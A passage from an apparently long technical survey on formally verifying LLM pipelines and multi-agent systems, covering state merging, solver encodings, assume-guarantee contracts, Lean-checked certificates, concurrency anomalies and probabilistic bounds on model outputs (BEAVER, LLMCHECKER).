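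The definitions also have gaps. The policy "after drafting an email, get a human review" reaches its violation state only if a second draft comes before the review, so a workflow that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops would pass. A developer can require a review before sending by using the optional approval check and listing the sending tool as sensitive.

The search can also miss runs with parallel branches, because it follows one edge at a time. Suppose one branch of the shop's workflow opens claims while a parallel branch issues labels. A real run performs both actions, but no single path through the graph contains both, so the search reports nothing. Covering such runs requires a product of the branches, as it does for several agents.

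*Agentproof* deliberately excludes the meaning of the model's outputs. *Lean4Agent* adds some meaning to a workflow graph by specifying conditions that must hold before each step and conditions that should hold after it. Its static check assumes that if the conditions before a model call hold, the call can produce a result that meets the conditions after it. A workflow that passes is consistent under that assumption, but the real model may still fail at any step.

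### What merging forgets

Agentproof could not verify the shop's pipeline. After the six answers arrive, the code branches on N (the item never arrived) and then on D (it arrived damaged). The search follows the yes branch for N, where the code opens a claim, and then the yes branch for D, where it issues a label. It reports a violation, even though the axiom N → ¬D rules out this run. The merged graph does not record the answer to N after the two N branches rejoin, so the search cannot use the axiom to exclude the yes branch at D. *Agentproof* treats every outgoing edge of a router as possible and leaves using conditions on edges to future work.

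The same thing happens whenever an answer at one stage limits the answers at a later one. If a yes at stage 2 rules out a yes at stage 7, the merged graph still contains paths with a yes at both. These paths are spurious, so the search remains sound but may raise false alarms. To remove them, the verifier has to keep the stage 2 answer in the state until stage 7, which can double the number of combinations in between.

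Storing m yes/no answers multiplies the number of combinations by up to 2^m. For the pipeline with 240 combinations, storing ten yes/no facts about earlier answers can raise the total to 245,760, and storing 20 can raise it to about 252 million. The search can drop an answer after the last axiom that refers to it, so the increase depends on how many answers it has to store at once.

Axioms that link distant calls therefore add the most work to the search. The table shows the effect for 40 yes/no questions. Its last column gives the largest number of combinations, at any point in the search, of the latest answer and the information the search must store, before pairing with the specification's automaton.

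| Axioms | Paths | What the search must remember | Most combinations after any one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,099,511,627,776 | nothing | 2 |
| No two adjacent yeses | 267,914,296 | the latest answer | 2 |
| Exactly one yes | 40 | whether there has been a yes | 3 |
| At most one yes in each pair, asked consecutively | 3,486,784,401 | the latest answer | 2 |
| At most one yes in each pair, asked 20 questions apart | 3,486,784,401 | up to 20 answers | 1,048,576 |

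The rule against adjacent yeses leaves 268 million paths after pruning, but is still easy to check with a merged search. The last two rows have the same axioms and number of paths, and differ only in question order. When the pairs are 20 questions apart, the search must store 20 answers by the time it reaches question 21. A verifier who can choose the order should therefore place linked questions next to each other, which also helps pruning.

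An axiom about distant calls isn't necessarily hard to check. If it depends only on a count or a flag, the verifier can add that to the state instead of the earlier answers. For example, "exactly one yes" links every question to every other, but the verifier only has to record whether any earlier answer was yes.

The verifier doesn't always have to choose by hand what to remember. *ESP* (Das, Lerner and Seigle, 2002) tracks only the branches whose two sides leave the specification's automaton in different states. In the shop, a yes to N moves the automaton to "claim opened", while a no leaves it where it was. Keeping those two cases apart, each with its answer to N, lets the axiom rule out a yes to D. The apology branch doesn't affect the automaton, so its two sides merge.

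ESP runs in polynomial time. Das and colleagues applied it to a version of the C compiler gcc with 140,000 lines of code and proved that all 646 calls to fprintf, a function that writes text to a file, write to valid, open files. In a pipeline, the same approach can lose precision when an answer has no immediate effect on the specification. Suppose the answer at stage 2 changes only the wording of a reply, but an axiom links it to a decision at stage 7. The two paths merge after stage 2, which discards the answer needed at stage 7.

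### Encoding all paths as one formula

Merging can also keep all the information. Baldoni and colleagues illustrate this with a small function:

```
if x < 5:
    y = y * 2
else:
    y = y * 3
return y
```

Let α and β stand for the starting values of x and y. An engine that keeps the paths apart reaches the last line with two states, one where y is 2β and one where y is 3β. An engine that merges them has one state, where y is ite(α < 5, 2β, 3β) and "ite" is short for "if-then-else". The merged path condition is α < 5 ∨ α ≥ 5 (∨ means "or"), which simplifies to "true". The merge loses no information, because the ite expression records which value goes with which condition.

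In the shop example, the code opens a claim exactly when N is yes and issues a label exactly when D is yes. One solver query therefore covers all 64 paths by checking whether N ∧ D ∧ (N → ¬D) can be true. It can't, so the specification holds. Pruning the paths one at a time took about a hundred queries.

Bounded model checking applies the method to every run up to a fixed length. For a pipeline of 20 steps, the formula is:

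Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(s₁₉, s₂₀) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(s₂₀))

Each s stands for the state after a given number of steps. The formula requires the run to start in a valid initial state, take only steps that the pipeline allows, and violate the specification at some point. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values describe a faulty run. If it proves that no such values exist, no run of up to 20 steps is faulty, but a longer run still might be.

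The formula grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the number of paths grows exponentially. Every answer keeps its own symbol, so an axiom that links stage 2 to stage 7 adds one condition. A merged search could have to track more than a million combinations for the pairs asked 20 questions apart, but these pairs add only 20 short conditions to the formula. If the violation is a fixed pair of answers, like N and D, the solver can decide the formula in time proportional to its length.

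But a formula that describes exponentially many paths can take exponential time to solve. Any formula with k yes/no variables can be encoded as a pipeline with k yes/no questions that breaks its rule exactly when the answers satisfy the formula. A method that verified every such pipeline quickly would solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

Some cases that look simple are hard for a solver. Suppose 11 calls each assign a message to one of ten members of staff, and the axioms forbid giving two messages to the same person. No assignment works, because there are more messages than staff. For standard SAT solvers without special techniques for counting, the work needed to prove this grows exponentially with the number of staff.

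Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, place the methods on a spectrum from fully separate paths to a single formula for the whole program. Merging leaves fewer states but makes each one harder to analyze, partly because long chains of "or" are hard to solve. It can also replace known values with symbols. If the shop's engine keeps the two cases of N apart, each state records whether the code opened a claim, and the engine can follow a later branch on that fact without calling the solver. In the merged state the value is ite(N, yes, no), so the same branch needs a solver query. An earlier implementation that merged wherever paths rejoined increased total solving time on two of the three programs tested.

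Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore estimate how often each variable will appear in later queries, and merge two states only if the variables that differ between them are expected to appear rarely. On 96 standard command-line programs, their engine achieved speedups of several orders of magnitude over previously published results. A poor estimate can slow the analysis but doesn't affect soundness, since merging groups paths without discarding any.

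In the shop, this rule would merge the two cases of R (refund wanted) immediately, because no later query about the specification involves R. It should keep the cases of N apart until the code has branched on D. For a pipeline, the estimate would have to count the axioms as well as the branches in the code, because the axiom connects N to D.

Merged states can grow large enough to cause problems. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) describes cases where the encoding grows at least in proportion to the number of states merged. Merging the results of a loop that might stop after any of 1,000 rounds could then produce an expression with 1,000 cases. The paper uses quantified formulas to merge such states. Quantifiers can cause trouble for solvers, but the paper reports significant speedups over both ordinary merging and exploring the paths separately.

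### Slices that cover many paths

Listing every path is impossible when a loop has no limit on its number of rounds. For ordinary programs, a piece of code can represent all these paths. Baldoni and colleagues describe program slicing, which extracts the smallest set of instructions that faithfully represents some part of a program's behavior. They also describe a method that groups paths that have the same slice with respect to the program's output. Slicing the shop's code for its one rule leaves only the branches on N and D and the two actions, so the 64 paths fall into four groups.

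AutoBug, the tool presented in *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution*, uses code in place of path conditions. It divides the program's paths into sets and represents each set by a shortened program, which the paper calls a generalized path constraint. To produce each one, it removes code that the paths in that set don't use, then statements that don't affect the property being checked. A language model then judges from the remaining code whether the property can fail.

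The following code adds up refunds for an order with any number of items:

```
total = 0
for item in order:
    write_to_log(item)
    if item.damaged:
        total = total + item.price
check(total <= amount_paid)
```

An order with n items has 2^n paths, since each item may or may not be damaged. Because n has no limit, an engine that unrolls the loop never finishes. Slicing removes the logging line because it doesn't affect the total. The runs could then be split into those with no damaged items and those with at least one. With no damaged items, the shortened program never adds anything, so the total stays at zero. With at least one, the program keeps the loop, and the same code covers every order size and every pattern of damage.

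A shortened program keeps only some of the original's statements, so a finite program has a finite number of shortened versions, even if it has infinitely many paths. That number can still grow exponentially, since n statements have up to 2^n subsets. Keeping a loop whole also leaves the hard reasoning to whatever reads the code. To prove that the total never exceeds the amount paid, the reader has to find a fact that holds after every iteration, such as that the total is at most the combined price of the items processed so far.

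In experiments, language models analyzed programs more accurately, and could handle larger ones, when AutoBug first broke the task into smaller parts. The gains were greatest for smaller models that run on consumer hardware and have particular difficulty with long programs. Larger models can process more code, but they need enterprise-grade hardware, which limits who can use them.

Better accuracy helps when looking for bugs, but a sound verifier can't miss any. A solver's procedure must rule out every possible assignment before it can conclude that a formula has no solution, and some solvers also print a proof that a separate program can check. A language model's verdict that a piece of code is safe is a prediction, so one wrong verdict can let a faulty program pass even if AutoBug divides the paths perfectly. If there are 20 pieces, each with a 95% chance of a correct verdict, and the errors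 are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are correct is about 36%.

A model's claim that a fault exists is easier to check than a claim that none exists. *Can Large Language Models Solve Path Constraints in Symbolic Execution?* (2025) prompts models for inputs that send a Python program down a chosen path. Running the program on a suggested input shows whether it takes that path, but no single run can confirm a model's claim that no such input exists.

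A verifier can slice an LLM pipeline's code without giving up the guarantee by sending the shortened code to a solver instead of a language model. This works well when the remaining code consists of branches on yes/no answers, as in the shop. If the code contains an unbounded loop, a person usually has to supply a fact that stays true after every round for the solver to check.

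## Proving stages and agents separately with contracts

Pruning and merging treat the pipeline as one program, but a verifier can also split it into stages and prove each one separately. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, requires a contract for each stage that states what the stage may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output.

Suppose the shop's pipeline grows to five stages, which read the message, look up the order, choose a remedy, carry it out and write the reply. If each stage has 30 paths, and any path through one can follow any path through the one before, the pipeline has 30^5 = 24,300,000 combined paths. With contracts, the verifier has three jobs:

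- For each stage, prove that every path turns an input that meets the assumption into an output that meets the guarantee. This takes 5 × 30 = 150 checks.
- For each of the four handovers, prove that one stage's guarantee implies the next stage's assumption.
- Prove that every incoming message meets the first assumption, and that the guarantees together imply the specification.

The incoming message meets the first stage's assumption, so that stage's output meets its guarantee and therefore the second stage's assumption. The same reasoning applies to each later stage. At a millisecond per check, the 150 path checks take 0.15 seconds, while checking all 24.3 million combined paths would take 6 hours and 45 minutes. A sixth stage would multiply the combined paths by 30 but add only 30 path checks and one handover.

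### Contracts that are too weak

The method works only if the contracts include every fact that a later stage needs. Suppose the specification forbids refunding more than the customer paid. The remedy stage always caps the refund at the order's price, but its contract guarantees only that the amount is positive. The payment stage assumes that the refund is no larger than the price. Both stages pass their own checks, but the check on the handover fails, because a €500 refund on a €40 order meets the guarantee and violates the assumption.

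The real code never produces that refund, so this is a false alarm. To remove it, the verifier adds the cap to the guarantee and checks the remedy stage's 30 paths again. Skipping the handover check would also remove the false alarm, but the payment stage's assumption would then go unchecked, which could hide real faults.

Counterexamples can show which facts a contract lacks. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, in which LLM agents propose contracts for the functions of ordinary programs and a bounded model checker tests them. One function reads four bytes of memory starting at an address p. An agent first proposes the assumption that p is not null. The checker finds a counterexample in which p is not null but fewer than four readable bytes follow it. No caller in the program passes such an address, so the agent strengthens the assumption to require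 four readable bytes starting at p, and the checker proves the function safe. When BMC-Agent checks the callers, it uses this contract in place of the function's code.

An assumption can exclude any counterexample, so BMC-Agent uses a solver to check that the observed callers can't violate the new assumption. Programs outside the codebase still could. On 29 Linux driver programs with known faults, BMC-Agent reached the fault in 18, compared with 10 for the same checker alone. Its proofs cover only a limited number of loop iterations. In a pipeline, the caller may be a model call, and inspecting code can't show what a model will write, so the shop would have to build the assumption into the answer format or check it in code.

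### Contracts that assume each other

In a pipeline that runs in one direction, each stage's assumptions depend on earlier stages, but two agents that exchange messages can depend on each other. Suppose a refund agent confirms that an item has been returned if the warehouse agent's record shows it, and the warehouse agent confirms the return if the refund agent's record shows it. Both agents satisfy their contracts, because each agent's confirmations are correct if the other's are. But if both records wrongly show a return, each agent confirms the other's mistake. The contracts don't rule this out, because "P implies Q" and "Q implies P" are both true when P and Q are both false.

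Reasoning about time can break the circle. Suppose both records start correct, and each agent relies only on what the other confirmed earlier. The first wrong confirmation would then need an earlier wrong one, so there can't be a first. This argument works for claims that something bad never happens, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If each agent promises to reply once the other has replied, both can keep their promises while waiting forever, which is a deadlock.

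### Contracts that hold most of the time

When a stage's guarantee depends on an unchecked model answer, the contract holds only with some probability. Suppose each of the five stages breaks its contract in at most 1% of pipeline runs. The share of runs in which at least one stage fails can't exceed the sum of the five rates, so at least 95% of runs meet every contract. This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. If each stage fails in exactly 1% of runs, the share of runs with a failure is 5% when no two stages fail in the same run, about 4.9% when the failures are independent, and 1% when all five fail together.

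The sum becomes useless in long pipelines, since 100 stages at 1% each give a limit of 100%. To keep the total for five stages below 1%, the shop would need each stage below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean runs per stage. The uncertainty also adds up, so five limits that each hold with 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 75% confidence. For 95% overall, each limit needs 99% confidence, which takes 459 clean runs instead of 300 to establish a rate below 1%.

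If all five stages need measuring, testing the assembled pipeline takes fewer runs than testing each stage separately. If every contract holds in 300 independent runs, the combined failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Separate failure rates are more useful when proofs or code checks cover most stages and only one or two need measuring.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such contracts for agents that act in the physical world. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules. The second checks whether the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and blocks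 a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and force.

If the layers meet their contracts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, or 0.97 if each is 0.99. Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This second bound is wrong if all three layers can fail in the same run. For example, if all three fail together in 1% of runs and none fails otherwise, it gives 2.97 − 2 + 0.03 = 1, or perfect safety, although 1% of runs fail. Joint failures are plausible if several layers use the same language model, so the first bound is the safer choice.

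They also give an exact formula, multiplying the probability that the first layer succeeds by the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. If each of five stages succeeds at least 99% of the time given that all earlier ones did, the pipeline succeeds at least 0.99^5 ≈ 95.1% of the time, again without assuming that the stages are independent.

The conditional rates have to be measured in the pipeline because a stage tested alone may receive easier inputs. Suppose the remedy stage works from a summary that an earlier call wrote. It fails on 0.5% of summaries that include the order number and 20% of those that omit it. Staff write the test summaries carefully, and only 1% lack the number, so the measured failure rate is about 0.7%. In the pipeline, the model omits the number from 10% of summaries, so the real rate is 2.45%. The shop could measure the stage on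 recorded summaries, or add "includes the order number" to the stage's assumption and have code check it.

Bensalem and colleagues point out that successive steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so 300 steps from one long run are not 300 independent samples.

### Certificates and a stability budget

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, attaches certificates that Lean 4 can check to the structured steps around a model. There are three main families:

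- Grounding certificates concern the claims in an answer. A model judges whether retrieved documents support or contradict each claim, and the code blocks the answer if too little of it has support or too much is contradicted.
- Embedding certificates concern search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the certificate limits how far it moves when someone rewords the text in any of a declared list of ways.
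- Action certificates give each tool call a precondition and a postcondition, and require the state after one call to be the state before the next.

When an answer fails, another operation finds the subset of its claims that passes and carries the most weight, and drops the rest.

Koomullil combines the layers of a pipeline through a stability budget, the largest change to the input that is sure to leave the final decision the same. Each layer i has a margin mᵢ, the size of change it tolerates, and a gain gᵢ, the most by which it can multiply a change before passing it on. The margin acts as an assumption about the incoming change, and the gain gives a guarantee about the outgoing one. The budget is

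B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ × g₂ × … × gᵢ₋₁)

Here is a small case with three layers.

| Layer | Gain | Margin | Growth before this layer | Limit on the input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.2 |

The third layer limits the budget to 0.2, even though it has the largest margin. An input change of 0.19 grows to 1.14 by the time it reaches that layer, just within its margin of 1.2.

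A layer that makes a yes/no decision has a gain of zero, because a change within its margin doesn't alter the decision and so doesn't pass to the next layer. In Koomullil's seven-layer example, the budget is 0.12, the margin of the first layer, even though the fourth layer's margin is only 0.08. The second layer has zero gain, so a change within that budget never reaches the fourth.

Lean has checked the proof for two layers. A short written proof by induction extends it to any number of layers, but Lean has not checked that extension, the budget formula, or the Universal Assurance Card, a record meant to accompany each answer and summarize its certificates. The compiled code covers 22 certificate types. Of its 46 checked statements, 17 use no axioms and the others depend on Lean's standard axioms or on declared assumptions. Five of those assumptions concern language models, people or sampling,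 and Lean can't prove them. One, for example, is that a model correctly judges which claims a document contradicts.

The budget also assumes each layer is deterministic, which a model call that samples its answer is not. Finding useful margins may be difficult too. In a trial on 64 long paragraphs, rewording changed the search results in 63% of cases with one embedding model, and the certificate's limit on movement was a poor predictor of these changes. A search step whose results change this easily has a small margin, which makes the whole budget small.

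An action certificate can be valid and still allow an unsafe operation if the rules behind it are incomplete. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into agents' runs. The certificates blocked 12, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The six operations that the certificates allowed all satisfied the declared rules. Five were deletions within a permitted limit, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, which no rule for the "move" tool forbade.

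### Workflow steps as predicates in Lean

*Lean4Agent* writes contracts for the steps of an agent's workflow. Each step has a plain-English instruction and lists of the variables it reads and writes. An LLM turns the instruction into preconditions and postconditions made of predicates. Some predicates have exact definitions in Lean, such as "this variable holds data in the required format". For the others, Lean checks only that the variable exists, and keeps the English description for an LLM to judge after a run. Lean then follows the workflow and tries to prove that earlier steps establish each step's preconditions.

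Other predicates track which information each step can see. In one programming workflow, a step that verifies a bug fix needs evidence from the step that made the fix. But every step runs without the earlier conversation, so the evidence never reaches the verifying step, and the workflow fails the check before anyone runs it. Removing the predicates about the workflow as a whole reduced the number of failing workflows for one task from 21 of 40 to 8.

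The experiments compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed, on each of two tasks and with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could explain much of the difference. The passing workflows also tended to have better retry loops.

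*Lean4Agent* assumes only that some possible result of a model call meets the call's postconditions, whereas a safety proof would need every possible result to meet them. After a run, it therefore checks whether the postconditions held, finds the step that probably failed and has an LLM rewrite that step. This raised the share of programming problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%. Part of that gain probably comes from having another attempt with test results available, since some rewrites did not use the verification results.

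Relying on LLM-written contracts seems to have done little harm in these tests. A manual review of 1,460 predicates in the 12 workflows found 36 errors, or 2.5%, and correcting them changed no verdict. But 34 of the 36 errors made conditions, mostly preconditions, too permissive, which can let a broken workflow pass. A review of 12 workflows can't show how often this would happen.

### Agents that run at the same time

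When agents work at the same time, their actions can interleave in different orders, which adds more execution paths. Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the required computation grows when a verifier checks the agents together, in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*. In their three scenarios, robots carry printed parts to a shared assembly station. The safety rules require some actions to happen in a certain order and forbid others from happening at the same time.

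GPT-5 reads the product requirements and safety rules and assigns tasks to the robots. Software turns the plan into an automaton that records the state of every robot. For each rule, it combines this automaton with the rule's automaton and searches the resulting product automaton for a violation. If it finds one, GPT-5 receives the events that led to the violation and revises the plan, up to five times. Lim and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times.

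| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parts | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Safety rules | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| States explored | 170 | 1,378 | 14,618 |
| Verification time | 0.10 s | 1.53 s | 25.46 s |
| Rules met by GPT-5 alone | 50.0% | 75.9% | 50.0% |
| Rules met with verification and repair | 92.5% | 91.7% | 86.3% |

From the first scenario to the third, the numbers of robots, parts and rules all doubled, while the number of states grew 86-fold and the verification time about 255-fold. The search runs separately for each rule, so most of the growth comes from combining the robots. Each robot can be idle, moving to a part, picking it up, carrying it or placing it. Four robots have 4 × 5 = 20 states if considered separately, but 5^4 = 625 combinations.

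Some plans still broke rules after repair because GPT-5 did not always correct the violations. A factory would have to reject any plan that hadn't passed verification.

Lim and colleagues chose to check the robots together in a joint automaton rather than separately with contracts, because a new plan can make one robot depend on another in a way that no existing contract covers. The contracts would need revising for each plan. For larger systems, the researchers name compositional verification, which checks components separately, as an option.

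### Excluding deadlock by construction

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a different approach for agents that communicate only through messages. A developer writes one global workflow, then generates a separate program for each agent from it. A message sequence chart draws each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between lines. It fixes the order of steps only where one depends on another, so a single chart can represent many interleavings, such as the 924 that are possible when two agents each take six independent steps.

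Every "if" and "while" in the workflow names the agent that makes the decision. In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, it sends the plan to the reviewer and then to an executor, and the two work at the same time. An orchestrator collects the reviewer's critique and the executor's result.

If the orchestrator processed whichever message arrived first, it could take the executor's result before the critique. The workflow doesn't allow that order, so the run could not finish correctly. In the generated programs, the planner prevents this by sending the orchestrator its choice of branch, and the orchestrator waits for the critique before taking the result. Loops need similar messages. If one agent tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat a step that involves another agent, it must send the other agent its decision each time so that the other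 agent can stop when the loop ends.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs follow the global workflow and never deadlock, and Lean 4 has checked all their results. The proof covers every valid workflow in their language, including those an LLM writes during a run. The generator matches every send with a receive, so the LLM doesn't have to.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the models' answers are right, the tools return correct results or the agents complete the task. An agent that never decides to leave a loop can also keep the others working forever without a deadlock. A workflow can also be free of deadlock but badly designed. In the review example, the executor may carry out the plan before the reviewer has read it. A developer who wants approval first must put it first in the global workflow, and the generated programs will keep that order.

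### Data that changes during a model call

Each agent in these charts keeps its own variables. If agents also share a database, a contract can be true when an agent reads the data and false by the time it acts. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation while the customer changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June, which is correct for the date it read but not for the new one.

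Khan calls this stale generation, and it also explains how the trial copy on the Kubernetes cluster ended up with a faulty image. Khan defines three related faults, in which an agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available, builds on another agent's work that is later withdrawn, or has its actions take effect in the wrong order. A model checker produced an example of each with two agents and at most four operations.

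When agents share data, each agent's contract must therefore state which changes by others the agent can tolerate and what it promises not to change. Software can enforce this by locking the data while an agent works, or by checking, before the agent writes, that nothing it read has changed. In Khan's tests, locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before the write added about 8% to token use on one workload and caused no clear increase on the others. Skipping the check when an agent writes nothing reduces the overhead, but it let 3% of sessions on one workload end with stale results.

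Khan reproduced one of these faults in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, where one update silently overwrote another. In sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of runs on three workloads, but Khan designed the first and third workloads to produce extreme rates, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

Khan used Verus to prove that the detection software finds exactly the four faults as defined, and that the locking and checking methods prevent stale generation. The definitions assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which some production systems enforce by replaying recorded answers. Without this guarantee, a model that reads outdated data may write what it would have written anyway, so the records alone can't show whether the outdated data made a difference.

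## Bounding what a single model call can write

Some specifications limit the wording of an answer, so a verifier can't replace the text with a label. Suppose the shop has a model write a short acknowledgement to each customer, and a rule forbids the word "refund" because staff haven't approved a refund yet. The possible answers to one prompt form a tree, which a verifier can prune much as it prunes branches in code. The result is usually a probability instead of a yes or no, because a language model gives almost every token some chance of coming next.

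### The tree of possible answers

The root of the tree is the empty answer, and every other node is a prefix, the first few tokens of an answer. A special end token finishes the answer. The verifier runs the model once (a forward pass) on the prompt and the prefix to get the probability of each possible next token. The probability of a prefix is the product of the token probabilities along its path from the root.

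Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes shell commands. It has 16 tokens, including the end token, and writes at most five per command, so it can write 54,241 different commands. A user asks for a list of files, and a safety rule forbids deleting files (`rm`), changing permissions (`chmod`) and reading the password file. If the first token is `rm`, nothing that follows can make the command safe, so a single forward pass lets the verifier drop all 3,616 commands that start that way.

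This works only if the rule is prefix-closed, meaning that once a prefix breaks the rule, every continuation does too. The rule "never write `rm`" is prefix-closed, but a rule that requires a date such as 2024-10-15 isn't, because "2024" breaks the rule and can still become a full date. Wadhwa and colleagues convert such rules by accepting any prefix that some continuation could complete. Under the converted rule, "2024-10" passes and "2024-x" fails immediately.

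The conversion helps much less with rules about what an answer must contain than with rules about what it must never contain, which allow much earlier pruning. Suppose every acknowledgement must include the order number. An unfinished reply that lacks the number could still include it later, so the verifier can't discard any reply until it ends.

### Bounds that hold at every step

BEAVER, the method that Wadhwa and colleagues developed, calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's answer satisfies a rule. It stores the permitted prefixes it has found in a tree called a token trie. The leaves of the trie form the frontier, which contains finished answers and unfinished prefixes. BEAVER repeats three steps:

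- It picks an unfinished prefix from the frontier.
- It runs one forward pass to get the probability of every possible next token.
- It adds the continuations that satisfy the rule to the trie, drops the others and updates the bounds.

The lower bound is the total probability of the finished answers on the frontier. The upper bound adds the probability of the unfinished prefixes, as if all their continuations would satisfy the rule.

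Suppose the shop's acknowledgement starts with "Thanks" with probability 0.6, "Refund" with probability 0.3 and "Hello" with probability 0.1. "Refund" breaks the rule, so BEAVER drops it. It then expands "Thanks", the more likely of the two remaining prefixes. After "Thanks", the model either stops, with total probability 0.5, or writes "refund", with total probability 0.1.

| | Finished and allowed | Unfinished | Dropped | Bounds |
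|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| After the first token | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
| After expanding "Thanks" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Only "Hello" remains. The true probability of following the rule is 0.5 if every reply that starts with "Hello" breaks it, and 0.6 if none does.

These bounds are sound, meaning that the true probability always lies between them. At any moment, every possible answer is a finished answer on the frontier, a continuation of a dropped prefix, or a continuation of an unfinished prefix. The finished answers satisfy the rule, and the continuations of dropped prefixes break it. The continuations of an unfinished prefix could do either, but their total probability can't exceed that of the prefix.

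The bounds also never get worse. Expanding a prefix replaces it with children whose total probability is no higher, so the upper bound can't rise. Finished answers stay on the frontier, so the lower bound can't fall. A user can stop BEAVER after any number of steps and still have valid bounds.

The choice of prefix to expand affects only the speed. BEAVER normally expands the most probable one. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried choosing prefixes at random in proportion to their probability, which gave slightly looser bounds.

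Real vocabularies are so large that BEAVER keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound. The bounds remain sound, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds can never be smaller than this added probability. On a task that tests for insecure code, it averaged 0.081 per prompt.

### How tight the bounds are

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on GSM-Symbolic, a set of math word problems, with up to 100 forward passes per problem. They compared it with a baseline that samples complete answers. Each new correct answer raises the baseline's lower bound by that answer's probability, and each new wrong answer lowers the upper bound by its probability. The table gives average bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

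| Model | Sampling: bounds | Sampling: passes | BEAVER: bounds | BEAVER: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.34 to 0.43 | 49 | 0.343 to 0.356 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.35 to 0.70 | 85 | 0.395 to 0.439 | 52 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.38 to 0.54 | 73 | 0.404 to 0.426 | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.43 to 0.55 | 60 | 0.435 to 0.454 | 33 |

BEAVER's bounds are six to eight times tighter and need about half as many forward passes. They establish that Llama beats Qwen3-30B and that the smallest model comes last. Wadhwa and colleagues also claim that the bounds clearly rank the three larger models, but Qwen2.5-14B's range contains all of Qwen3-30B's and overlaps Llama's, so the bounds don't show where it ranks among the three.

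Sampling is inefficient because it keeps producing the same likely answers and continues answers that have already broken the rule. In the shell example, ten samples took 34 forward passes but gave only four different commands, with bounds of 0.448 to 0.93. BEAVER reached bounds of 0.7 to 0.8 after ten passes.

The baseline is weak, though, if the user can accept a small chance of error. The shop's 300-run test for contradictions would also work here if every run used the same prompt. It only counts violations, so it needs no token probabilities and takes the same number of samples whether the answers have five tokens or 5,000.

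BEAVER's bounds are certain, but they depend heavily on the length of the reply. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion, so finding it barely raises the lower bound. The upper bound can still fall quickly if a likely prefix breaks the rule early. So for long replies, BEAVER is much better at proving that a prompt is risky than at proving that it is safe.

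Wadhwa and colleagues also tested BEAVER on four safety tasks, which covered leaks of email data from the Enron archive, stereotypes, toxic language and insecure code. Average times ranged from 9.4 seconds per prompt for the email task to 18.8 seconds for the code task, and the trie took less than 5 MB of memory. With all tokens kept, BEAVER classified 158 of 318 toxicity prompts as high-risk for Gemma-3-12B and none for Qwen3-4B. On the code task, it classified 113 of 204 prompts as high-risk for Gemma-3-12B and 89 for Qwen3-4B. Across an earlier set of tasks, BEAVER found three to four times as many high-risk cases as sampling did with the same budget.

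The results apply only to the settings that the verifier used, such as temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.33 raised the number of high-risk code prompts for Qwen3-30B from 86 to 128. Lower temperatures make the bounds tighter, but they also change the distribution of what the model writes, so bounds verified at one temperature do not apply to a model run at another.

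### Turning the tree into a Markov chain

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, which converts part of the tree into a form that an existing model checker can read. The user sets a maximum length L, a probability threshold α and a token limit k. At each step, LLMCHECKER takes the most likely tokens in order until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has taken k tokens.

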